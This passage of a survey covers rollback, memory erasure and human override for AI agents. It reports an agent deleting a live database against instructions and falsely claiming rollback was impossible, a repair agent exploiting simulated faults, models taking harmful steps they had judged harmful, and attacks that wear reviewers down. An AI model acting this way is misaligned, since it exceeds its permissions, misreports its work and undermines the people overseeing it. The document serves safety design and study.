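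It may also be unclear whether there is anything to reverse. Suppose the hotel's website times out instead of returning "no rooms left". *Evidence-Guided Recovery* notes that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened, so the hotel may have reserved a room and failed only to send the reply. Trying again could book two rooms, and giving up could leave the user paying for one. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that the software sends with a request and repeats if it tries again, so that the hotel can recognise the repeat. The hotel's system has to support such keys, because a record on the assistant's side can't replace one on the hotel's. If the hotel's system doesn't support them, the assistant should look up the user's reservations before doing anything else.

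Designers disagree about what software should do when an action has no compensation. RAC looks for a matching "cancel" operation in the developer's settings and in the tool's description, and finally uses a language model to find one. If it finds none, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This avoids an error whenever an agent prints a line of text, but it treats a sent email as equally harmless. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach in a system of agents that repairs cloud services. It either refuses an action that can't be undone or changes it into one that can, for instance by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. This rule would prevent the clinic assistant from sending any email. Holding irreversible actions back until the end, as Atomix does, seems the best compromise for an everyday assistant, although it works only if the developer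 has classified each tool correctly.

A user could judge these risks better if the software set out the recovery steps in advance. *POLAR* (2026) does this by deriving a recovery sequence from a formal description of the tools and their relations. With such a sequence, the clinic assistant's user could learn before approving the trip that a failure at the hotel stage would cost €5. The paper contrasts this approach with STRATUS and with SagaLLM, in which a language model plans the compensations along with the task. In both of those systems, a person can inspect a rollback only after it has run.

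### Recovery rates and overhead

GoEX is a design, and Patil and colleagues report no recovery rates for it. Later systems have been tested, but the tests measure different things.

| System | Test | Result | Comparison | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 13 cloud faults, with GPT-4o | 69.2% repaired | 23.1% when retrying without undo; 15.4% with a single attempt | 812 seconds per problem, against 73 for a single attempt |
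| Atomix | 30 retail customer-service tasks, with a 30% fault rate per tool call | 57% completed cleanly | 53% with checkpoints and replay; 0–7% with six other methods | Microseconds per tool call |
| RAC | Flights for three people, where the third booking always fails; three runs | 2 of 3 runs left nothing behind | SagaLLM 1 of 3; ordinary agents 0 of 3 | 189,000 tokens, against 95,000 for SagaLLM |
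| Cordon | 15 rollbacks of local state | All 15 could resume correctly | None | 4.17 milliseconds (median) |

STRATUS gives the clearest evidence that undo itself helps. Before a repair, it records the state of the cloud service. It then runs up to 20 commands and checks whether the problem has become more severe, measuring severity by a weighted count of alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. If severity has risen, say from 15 to 30, it restores the recorded state and tries something else. Retrying without undo took 1,222 seconds, longer than retrying with it, so most of the extra time comes from making several attempts rather than from undoing them. In a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved half, but in eight problems it exploited simulated faults that disappeared after a restart, which real hardware faults and wrong settings usually would not.

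STRATUS also has two advantages over the clinic assistant. Kubernetes can return to a recorded configuration, and alerts show when a repair has made things worse. Nothing raises an alert when an assistant books the wrong clinic. All the systems recognise a failed booking, but a booking that succeeds when it shouldn't is harder to detect. The gym assistant, for example, treated removing a stranger from the waiting list as part of a successful task.

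In Atomix's tests, ordinary saga compensation was among the six methods that reached at most 7%. Mohammadi and colleagues built these versions for comparison, and a 30% fault rate is a stress test, not an estimate of everyday conditions. Atomix helped most with faults that occurred after an action had taken effect but before the reply arrived, like the hotel's timeout. Its lead over checkpoints and replay was a single task out of 30. The stronger argument for Atomix comes from a separate test of irreversible actions, in which it stopped all 500 emails that it should have stopped and released all 500 that it should have sent.

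RAC's test is the closest to the clinic trip, and its results are the least reassuring. Three runs are too few to rank the systems. When Perera and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs, and they attributed the failures to hallucinations. They also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it, so its scores may not reflect the original version. In one scheduling test without the usual limits, SagaLLM got stuck in a replanning loop and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. With real bookings, each of those would be a request to an outside company.

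Cordon's rollback is fast because it covers only local state, which software can restore exactly. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only record what happened and support compensation.

### What the frameworks ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners advise organisations to classify agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. They recommend putting reversibility ahead of efficiency gains until security practices mature. Their most specific advice on rollback is that developers should keep earlier versions of the agent, so that operators can return to known-good behaviour if it becomes unpredictable. Restoring an earlier version could remove a faulty update, but it wouldn't cancel an appointment at Northside. The agencies also recommend that people be able to audit and reverse an agent's completed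 tasks, but they don't say how.

In Singapore's framework, IMDA treats reversibility as one factor that determines how much harm an error can do. It contrasts a meeting, which an agent can easily change, with an email to an outsider, which an agent cannot easily change. It also warns that changes that create obligations, such as a contract or a sale, may be hard to reverse.

IMDA's case study describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT request by the severity of an error, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review the work. About 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, counted as fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample in biweekly audits. People alone handle the riskiest 10%, such as security changes. The fully reversible category looks too broad. An administrator can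 withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but can't undo the disclosure of any files the employee read before the audit.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is more direct. Criterion AGT.3.4 of its addendum requires government agencies to build in fail-safes, such as automatic rollback, that auditors can check. They must also set minimum technical requirements for kill switches, which shut an agent down. The addendum's introduction links kill switches, rollback and a return to the last known safe state to criterion 147. But the criterion itself, on the Digital Transformation Agency's decommissioning page, covers only shutting agents down and clearing their memory, tools and logs. An agency could therefore meet this criterion by stopping the gym assistant without restoring anyone's place on the waiting list.

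### Who tests that reversal works

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent deleted the app's live database despite instructions not to change anything, then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating the databases that agents use during development from live ones. The separation limits future damage, but the false statement about rollback matters just as much, because a user who believed it might have started rebuilding the data by hand. An agent that wrongly promised a rollback could also lead its user to approve an irreversible action.

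A successful trial is the only good evidence that a reversal works, and the frameworks are vague about who should run one. The six agencies tell suppliers and operators to develop and test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, but they don't assign anyone to test rollback after an ordinary mistake. The Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to assess how well tools recover from faults, which would establish whether a booking tool works again after a crash but not whether it can cancel a booking. According to Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector*, the agency's underlying AI standard advises supporting systems with rollback and testing the systems regularly. This is closer to testing reversal, although the regular tests needn't include a rollback. Dayos's scores, as IMDA presents them, record a judgement about whether people can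 undo an action rather than the result of a trial.

GoEX can run such a trial. A language model writes a small imitation of the database, and the software performs the action and its reversal there, then reports the outcome to the user. This catches crude errors with little effort. But the same kind of model writes both the reversal and the imitation, so both may omit the same thing, such as an automatic email that the real system sends whenever someone changes an entry.

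It would make sense for tool makers and assistant providers to divide the testing. The company that supplies the clinic's booking software can best test whether "cancel" fully reverses "book", which means checking whether the slot becomes free again, whether the patient still gets a reminder and whether a fee applies. RAC lets a tool's maker declare such a pair once, in the tool's description, for every agent that uses it. The assistant's provider can then test whole sequences, including cases where the hotel's reply never arrives, the railway refuses the refund or the permission to cancel has expired.

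## Correcting and deleting what an agent remembers

An assistant that has cancelled a visit to Northside still stores the false preference that led to the booking, and may book Northside again next month. It also still stores "has migraines", a true entry that the user may no longer want it to keep. Deleting either entry from a list is not enough to remove it, because the software has usually copied it, summarised it or used it to write something else.

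### Where one fact ends up

The user mentioned the headaches in a conversation on 18 April. The software stored the conversation, computed an embedding of it for search and wrote the memory M12, "has migraines". Later it merged M12 with other entries into a profile. It put M12 into the model's input for the clinic booking, and the model produced a booking form and then a new memory, M31. Suppose the user now deletes only M12 from the list of saved memories.

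```
Conversation of 18 April                             remains
├── Embedding of the conversation                    remains
├── Training data, if the provider trains on chats   remains
└── Saved memory M12, "has migraines"                DELETED
    ├── Embedding of M12                             may remain
    ├── Profile, "migraines; prefers mornings"       remains
    ├── Cached input for the booking                 remains until it expires
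    ├── Audit log, entries 2 and 5                   remain
    ├── M31, "follow-up booked, Tuesday 8.30"        remains
    └── Booking form at the clinic, "migraine"       remains

Last night's backup: another copy of nearly everything above
```

The assistant can still find the mention of headaches in the old conversation, and may save M12 again. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which Microsoft's Copilot used a fact from the chat history after the user had removed it from the saved memories.

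Deleting an entry can also create a new copy. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) found that the delete operation in Mem0, an open-source memory system for agents, writes the old text into a history table. Deleted rows may also stay in unused parts of a database file, and deleted embeddings may stay in the search index. An attacker can recover much of the original text from a leftover embedding.

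Deleting a conversation doesn't change a model that the provider has already trained on it. A separate research field, machine unlearning, studies how to remove information from trained models.

### Deleting everything derived from an item

Ohrimenko proposes a strict rule: if the user deletes an item, the software must also delete everything that a model wrote with that item in its input, then everything written from those items, and so on. For an item m, the set to delete is

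D(m) = {m} ∪ D(m₁) ∪ D(m₂) ∪ …

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the items that the model wrote with m in its input. For the conversation of 18 April, the set includes M12, the profile and M31. M31 contains nothing about health, but the software can't tell which parts of an input shaped the output, so the rule assumes that all of them did.

The rule is still needed when a model can see only recent messages. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, the model sees only the last five. The user's statement that they live in Paris is no longer among them, but a reply based on it is still visible, so the model can still work out where the user lives.

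To follow the rule, a system must give every stored item an identifier and, for each item a model wrote, record what was in the model's input. It must also record where the copies are, including those in indexes, caches and backups, and which outside organisations received the information. The audit log of the clinic booking already lists the model's inputs, but the provider would have to keep that list for as long as it keeps the memories.

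The strict rule can delete a lot. Ameur and colleagues found that if a memory draws on f messages, and users ask the system to forget a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1% chance of being forgotten, a memory written from four messages has a 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 probability of surviving, compared with 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for one written from 100 messages. In the paper's tests, forgetting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of derived memories when the model worked from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries. The memories written from four messages also led to better answers, so showing the model less seems worthwhile even apart from deletion. The system can also have the model rewrite lost summaries from the surviving messages, which restored the quality of answers and required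 one model call per affected session.

Even a complete list of derived items misses facts that can be inferred from other messages. Suppose a user cancelled dinner because of a headache, asked for a neurologist's address and, another time, asked for a seat away from bright lights. None of these messages mentions migraines, but the headache together with either of the other two suggests them. Deleting the headache message removes both combinations, whereas deleting only the request for the neurologist's address leaves the headache and seating messages, which still suggest migraines.

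Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemCut* with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. When they deleted the message that stated a secret and everything derived from it, a model given the remaining evidence still worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets. They then deleted ten more messages per secret, which a model chose from twenty search results. That left 39% to 76% recoverable, although deleting five well-chosen messages would always have been enough. The search often missed evidence that didn't resemble the user's request. Because Zhang and colleagues wrote the conversations so that each secret would leave a trail of evidence, the results don't show how often real facts do. An assistant that has handled someone's appointments, shopping and travel for a year would probably hold many such trails.

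### Hiding, erasing and correcting

Some memory systems gradually lower the rank of entries they haven't used recently. This can keep an outdated preference out of most bookings, but it doesn't erase the entry, and the right search will still find it. An instruction not to mention a user's migraines is even weaker, because the model has to read about the migraines to follow it.

Hiding an entry may be enough if the user only wants the assistant to stop using it. Under Ohrimenko's definition, hiding counts as deletion if the model never receives the item again. Hiding isn't enough if someone steals the database or a backup, because the thief doesn't have to use the assistant's search.

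Correction has a similar problem. Suppose a doctor concludes that the user has tension headaches, not migraines, and the user tells the assistant. The software can easily replace the text of M12, but the profile still mentions migraines, and the software may have inferred from them that the user wants a dark hotel room. That inference has lost its basis. It may still be true, but the software should stop relying on it until the user confirms it.

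Current systems rarely follow a correction that far. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark by Jung and colleagues in which systems scored 3% on carrying changes through to dependent entries. They also cite work by Kwon showing that a memory containing an outdated conclusion without its source is worse than an empty one, because the system can no longer correct the conclusion. This could happen to the clinic assistant if the user deleted the 18 April conversation but M12 stayed in the store.

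A corrected entry can keep its old value, marked as out of date. This helps explain earlier actions, such as why the assistant wrote "migraine" on a form. If someone requests erasure, the old value must be deleted too.

### Restoring an earlier version of the memory

If an attacker has poisoned a memory store, restoring last week's backup looks like an easy remedy. But a restore reverses every change since the backup, including the user's own deletions. Suppose the provider restores a copy from 1 September:

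| Date | What happened | After the restore |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | The user erased every record of the migraines | The records are back |
| 5 September | The user withdrew the assistant's permission to make bookings | The permission is back |
| 7 September | The user gave a new address | The assistant has the old address |
| 8 September | The assistant saved the Northside entry | The entry is gone, as intended |

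To prevent the first two errors, the provider has to keep a list of deletions and a record of the current permissions outside the backup. After a restore, the software should repeat the deletions and check the permissions before the assistant starts work. The list should contain identifiers such as "M12" rather than the deleted text, because storing the text would preserve what the user asked to erase.

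Permissions can also carry a version number, which Ding and colleagues call a permission epoch. If the number rose from 4 to 5 when the user withdrew permission on 5 September, a booking service that knows the current number can refuse a request that relies on version 4.

When the system can identify what it derived from the Northside entry, it can delete just those items. Ding and colleagues describe a method by Zhao and colleagues that withdraws all the derived items at once, then puts back only those that pass a check. A full restore makes sense mainly when nobody can tell how far the false information has spread.

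### Tests of requests to forget

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how systems handled 135 requests to forget something, made across 50 long, invented conversations. The study also ran each conversation without the requests, so that a system couldn't get credit for forgetting something it had never stored. A request passed only if the system did not reveal the fact afterwards even under attempts to extract it, could still learn similar facts, and remembered everything else the test asked about.

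None of the six memory systems passed more than 1.5% of the requests with any of three language models. The test was strict, since one wrong answer meant failure, but the systems also did poorly on direct questions alone, scoring between 7.1% and 40.6%. A basic retrieval system could not delete anything, so it stored each request to forget as another message. If the clinic assistant used such a system, it would keep its existing records of a patient's migraines and add the message "please forget my migraines" to them.

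Some systems deleted too much. LangMem, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, removed facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. Replacing a fact with a new one worked better. With the two stronger models, every system scored at least 61.9% on questions about the new value. But the old value often remained in the store, and no system scored above 30.5% on resisting attempts to extract it.

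Xie and colleagues tested only memories of conversations. An agent that uses tools, such as a booking assistant, may also leave information in caches, logs and outside services, so deleting it is probably harder than in the systems they tested.

### The AOEP-v0 pilot

Ding and colleagues' Always-On Evaluation Protocol, AOEP-v0, tests whether a system recalls the right facts and keeps track of deletions, permissions and sources. Each test is a stream of events. For example, a user stores a billing detail, the system restarts and receives the same event again, a colleague proposes a different value, and the user then asks for deletion.

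Every event has a type, such as write, delete, share or rollback. It also has a key that identifies repeats, links to the events it replaces or contradicts, the permission epoch, the source and how far to trust it, and any limits on retention. The test software removes fields that would give away the expected result and delivers the events one at a time. At the end, it sends the system neutral questions, reconstructs the system's state from the answers, and checks that state using fixed rules rather than a language model judge.

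The protocol gives two scores because a single score would overrate a system with no memory, which can't leak anything. The first counts obligations, such as recording a deletion, reporting the current permission epoch or refusing a task whose permission has lapsed. The second counts checks for leaks, such as whether a deleted value is still visible.

Ding and colleagues ran seven systems through nine sequences of events. The five real memory systems used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

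| System | Obligations met, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| All events stored as text, most recent retrieved | 7 | 40 |
| All events in the model's input | 7 | 40 |
| All events stored as text, retrieved by similarity | 7 | 40 |
| Imitation of Mem0, which extracts short facts | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself | 3 | 36 |

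The three systems that stored events as text could identify whether the user had deleted a value, because the text contained the request. They couldn't report the current permission epoch, flag a conflict between two users or list rollbacks, because they kept no records of these. Mem0 did worse because extracting short facts discarded the links and trust levels. It also retrieved a deleted billing address in one test.

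The gap persisted when Ding and colleagues changed the set-up. Four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters met four or seven obligations when their input included every event. In streams built from real operations in simulated apps, the fixed program met all seven obligations and the other systems met three to six.

The pilot is small, and the test's design partly determines its result. A system that has never kept a permission epoch will fail a question about one, while a program that applies the test's own rules should get full marks. All the models were also much weaker than those in current assistants. Ding and colleagues say that they still need to add a permission epoch, a deletion list and trust levels to a system such as Mem0 and run the tests again. Until someone does, it will be unclear whether the systems failed because they lack a feature, which developers could add fairly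 easily, or because of a deeper flaw in how they extract facts. The leaked billing address is more worrying than the missing epochs, because Mem0 is supposed to support deletion.

### Rectification and erasure under the GDPR

Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement. The user with tension headaches could rely on this article.

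Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on any of six grounds:

- The organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects to the use, and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. (An objection to direct marketing needs no weighing of reasons.)
- The organisation used the data unlawfully.
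- EU or national law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

The right to erasure doesn't apply where an organisation needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a duty under EU or national law, a public task, public health, or legal claims. It also doesn't apply to data needed for archiving, research or statistics if erasure would seriously hinder that work.

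Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so a profile or an inference about the user normally counts, whoever wrote it. An inference is harder to correct than a stated fact, because "Probably has migraines" may accurately record what the software estimated even though the user has never had one. Article 19 also requires the organisation to tell recipients about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The assistant's provider might therefore have to notify the clinic, which may have a legal duty to keep its own medical records.

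*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), calls for designers to plan agent memory from the start so that people can exercise all their GDPR rights. It recommends that organisations make memory searchable and erasable, separate it by purpose and user, set strict retention periods, and trace where data came from and how it changed. It also calls for users to be able to turn off persistent memory in some cases, which it distinguishes from prompting the agent to ignore what it has stored.

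In January 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that the complexity of agents can make it harder for people to exercise their rights, and concluded that a system's design affects how they can do so. The evidence on summaries fits this conclusion, because a provider that hasn't recorded what went into a summary can't easily comply with a later request to erase one of its sources.

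### Erasure and the audit log

A good audit log contains much of what a user may want to erase. But if the user deletes the entries for a clinic booking, they may be unable to prove that the assistant disclosed their diagnosis. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, describes activity logs as a "shadow memory" that can protect people by making actions traceable, but can also become a means of excessive surveillance.

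The law doesn't settle in advance whether an organisation must erase a memory or keep the log that records it. An organisation can refuse to erase a log that EU law requires it to keep, but only to the extent of that requirement, and the AI Act doesn't require every log to contain the full text of a memory. Under the Australian Government's criterion on memory, agencies should both provide ways to purge memory and capture the prompts, inputs and outputs they need for their records, so they have to reconcile the two themselves.

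A court that needs evidence can make a company keep data it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

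OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order suspended this for ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and for most business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also didn't affect business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and answers.

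OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The parties agreed to this and the court approved it in October, without ruling that users' privacy outweighed the need for evidence. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving data from accounts linked to a list of website domains. If a user in the US deleted a chat about migraines in June 2025, OpenAI may therefore still hold it in a separate store that only a small legal and security team can open.

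The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only those under EU or member-state law, so it doesn't directly cover an American court order. OpenAI might have relied on the separate exception for legal claims, but the agreement removed the need to test that argument for users in Europe.

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright asked the court to sanction it, partly for deleting ChatGPT logs. OpenAI rejects the accusations, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). In early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the copyright claims, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

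### Keeping a useful log without keeping everything

One answer is to keep events and content in separate stores. The audit log would record that the assistant used M12, a health entry, in a booking at 9.14, while another store would hold the words "has migraines". After an erasure request, the provider would delete the words and keep the event. The log could still show that the assistant sent health information to the clinic without approval. Without the words, though, it would be less useful for finding the cause of a mistake, as Zhu and Pu's tests with blanked-out content showed.

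Redaction does something similar within a single log, for instance by replacing "migraine" with "health condition". It works well for structured fields and less well for free text, where a filter may miss "the usual headaches". Redacting an entry also breaks a hash chain that covers the original text.

Short retention periods limit how much there is to erase, steal or hand over to a court. The AEPD suggests a selective "no log" policy for shared components such as a language model, whose logs would record the origin and type of each request but not its content. The organisation could then keep the content in a separate log for each purpose. The New York Times case suggests that not storing data protects users' privacy better than promising to delete it later, because a court can suspend a 30-day deletion schedule. But an assistant that stores nothing can't remember its user, and a log kept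 only briefly may be deleted before anyone notices a poisoned memory.

Destroying encryption keys can make data unreadable even in copies that the provider can't easily find. The software encrypts each item with its own key and destroys that key to erase the item. The encrypted text may survive in old backups, and if a hash chain covers that text, the chain stays valid.

Giving each item its own key doesn't solve the problem of derived memories, because the profile has its own key too. Ameur and colleagues compute each derived item's key from the keys of everything in the model's input, so M12's key depends on the conversation's key, and the profile's key depends on M12's. The system can alter its master key so that it no longer produces the conversation's key but still produces the keys of unrelated items. M12 and the profile then become unreadable too, and nobody has to locate them.

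The test used ten long conversations with planted secrets and assumed an attacker who had every file and the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 of 71 forgotten secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had its own key, and none with the linked keys. The method doesn't erase what a model learned in training, what the user repeated in another conversation or what the assistant had already sent to the clinic. It also fails if an old master key survives in a backup, so the provider has to keep the master key out of ordinary backups. Under a preservation order like the one against OpenAI, the provider would have to stop destroying the keys to any data the order covered.

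## Human override: approving, interrupting and stopping an agent

Logs, permissions, rollback and deletion all depend on people at some point. Someone has to agree to a wider permission, notice that a booking is wrong or ask the provider to erase a memory. Human override lets people approve or refuse an agent's action beforehand, interrupt a task midway, or shut the agent down.

### What each power needs

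An approval gate is useful only if people can see what they are approving. For the clinic booking, the assistant should show the user the completed form, not just ask whether it may make a booking. The request should expire, because the agent can wait indefinitely and the free slot may be taken in the meantime. Just before submission, the software should check that the form has not changed since the user approved it. The assistant has sent nothing while the request is open, so the safe course is to treat silence as a refusal. IMDA advises organisations to deny an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable or no approval policy covers it.

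Interruption has to work much faster. In the clinic log, the free slots came back at 09:14:08 and the booking went out at 09:14:11. A user watching would have had three seconds to spot a mistake and press a button. Interruption therefore suits longer tasks, where the user can see what the agent has done, what comes next and which step is final. When the user presses the button, the software itself should hold all further tool calls, because a stop message to the model might arrive after the next booking.

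An agent may need to check on an unfinished action before it can pause safely. If the user interrupts it while it is waiting for the hotel's reply about the clinic trip, the software should first find out whether the hotel has reserved a room. It can then leave the visit and the train ticket as they are until the user decides whether to continue, change the plan or cancel.

Shutdown is for an agent that nobody should trust any longer, for instance because an intruder controls it. Ending the program isn't enough. The clinic assistant also has a trigger that starts it when the clinic writes, a task for Monday, a token for the mailbox and perhaps a sub-agent that is buying the train ticket. Whoever shuts it down needs a list of all these, and a sensible order would be:

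1. Block every new tool call at the gateway between the agent and its tools.
2. Cancel triggers, scheduled tasks and queued messages.
3. Revoke the agent's tokens, including refresh tokens and any it passed to sub-agents.
4. Stop the agent and its sub-agents.
5. Save the logs and memory for investigators, and give a person the list of unfinished business.

Blocking the agent's calls comes first because a block can take effect before the next call, while revoking its access may be slow. The agent is safely stopped when nothing can act for the user or restart by itself, and someone knows about any outstanding commitments, such as a visit on Tuesday.

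### Who decides when a person steps in

The AI Act's text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4), the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
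- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The power to disregard an output suits a system that ranks job applicants, because a recruiter can ignore the ranking. But an agent's output may already be an action. Once the clinic has accepted a booking, nobody can disregard it, and it may be too late to reverse it. The stop button covers interruption, but the article doesn't define a safe state or mention credentials or sub-agents. It also has no general rule that a person must approve actions beforehand. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Providers of other high-risk agents will have to decide for themselves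 where to require approval.

Outcome Manage 2.4 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. The accompanying suggestions in NIST's *Manage* include setting thresholds for deactivation, keeping a backup system, preserving evidence, finding the root cause and deciding in advance what a repaired component must achieve before it returns to service. A hospital that relied on a booking agent would need a backup because patients would keep requesting appointments. The guidance has no specific advice on agents' credentials, though NIST is revising the framework.

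The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise, an agent with a poisoned memory would judge whether its own booking looked suspicious. The agencies also recommend that agents stop and ask a person in uncertain situations. These two recommendations are compatible if the agent can add approval requests but never remove any.

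An agent may correctly judge that a step is harmful and still take it. *SEAM* (2026) tested models that operate a computer through its screen. It asked each model whether a harmful step should go ahead, and separately let the model carry out the task. Across five configurations, models that had answered "stop" still took the harmful step in 16% to 68% of runs. They took it more often when they had answered "proceed", so their answers partly predicted their actions. Software that held the action whenever a model answered "stop" would have prevented harm that the models caused when left alone.

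IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

| Level | What the person does | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Approves the mailbox search, the calendar query and the booking |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps; can pause the agent or take over at any time | Approves the booking, or changes its time |
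| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps and handles failures | Approves only a fee above €100 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing; may audit afterwards | Reads a list of bookings at the end of the week |

An assistant can have different levels of autonomy for different actions. It might query the calendar freely but need a person's approval to make the booking. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and for any others the user chooses. It counts sending communications as irreversible, so the assistant would need approval to send the clinic form.

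IMDA's case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, shows how a product can mix the levels. The agent reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can be permanent. If a command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy asks again, even when the user has approved similar ones.

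### How people use approval requests

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. But users rejected 39% of whole plans. One likely reason is that a plan arrives at a natural break and describes the work in terms the user cares about.

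Many users switch off approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules covered tools such as Python, which can run almost any program.

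*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

Most approval requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

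The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing the requests with automated review. But even if people protecting their own files caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

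People do no better when nobody asks them to check anything. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Li and colleagues also found that people who knew about the risks often failed to protect themselves, so Article 14's provision on awareness of automation bias may achieve little by itself.

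### One harmful request among a hundred

Suppose the clinic assistant spends a day on errands and asks for approval 100 times. Ninety-nine requests are harmless, and one would send a letter from the user's lawyer to a stranger. The harmful request is equally likely to come at any point. If the user catches 17% of harmful requests in the first half of the day and 5% in the second, as Anthropic's figures roughly suggest, the chance of catching this one is

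0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.11

or 11%. Without fatigue it would be 17%.

Now suppose the software asks only about payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, which leaves five requests. The user is still fresh when the harmful one arrives, so the chance returns to 17% if the rule covers this kind of action. If the rule covers only a share *c* of harmful actions, the chance is 0.17*c*. The rule then beats asking about everything only if *c* is above 0.11 / 0.17, or about 65%. A narrow rule that omits email attachments could easily be worse than asking all 100 requests.

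Fewer requests also leave the user time to read each one. At 16 seconds each, 100 requests take about 27 minutes, while five take less than three minutes even at 33 seconds each. If the extra detail let the user catch half of the harmful requests they saw, and a rule required approval for 90% of harmful actions, the user would stop 45% of harmful actions, about four times as many as before.

The example also shows why oversight is hard to measure. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. In this example, a perfect reviewer would reject one request and somebody who approved everything unread would reject none, so their override rates of 1% and 0% are too close to distinguish them reliably. Response times help more, because nobody can check a medical form in half a second. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)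 recommends testing reviewers more directly by putting known errors into the stream of requests and counting how many they catch.

Attackers can exploit fatigue too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, some of which is used up by each request, and models an attack that floods the reviewer with requests. Turan presents this as a modelling result that still needs to be tested with people.

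### Requests that people can judge

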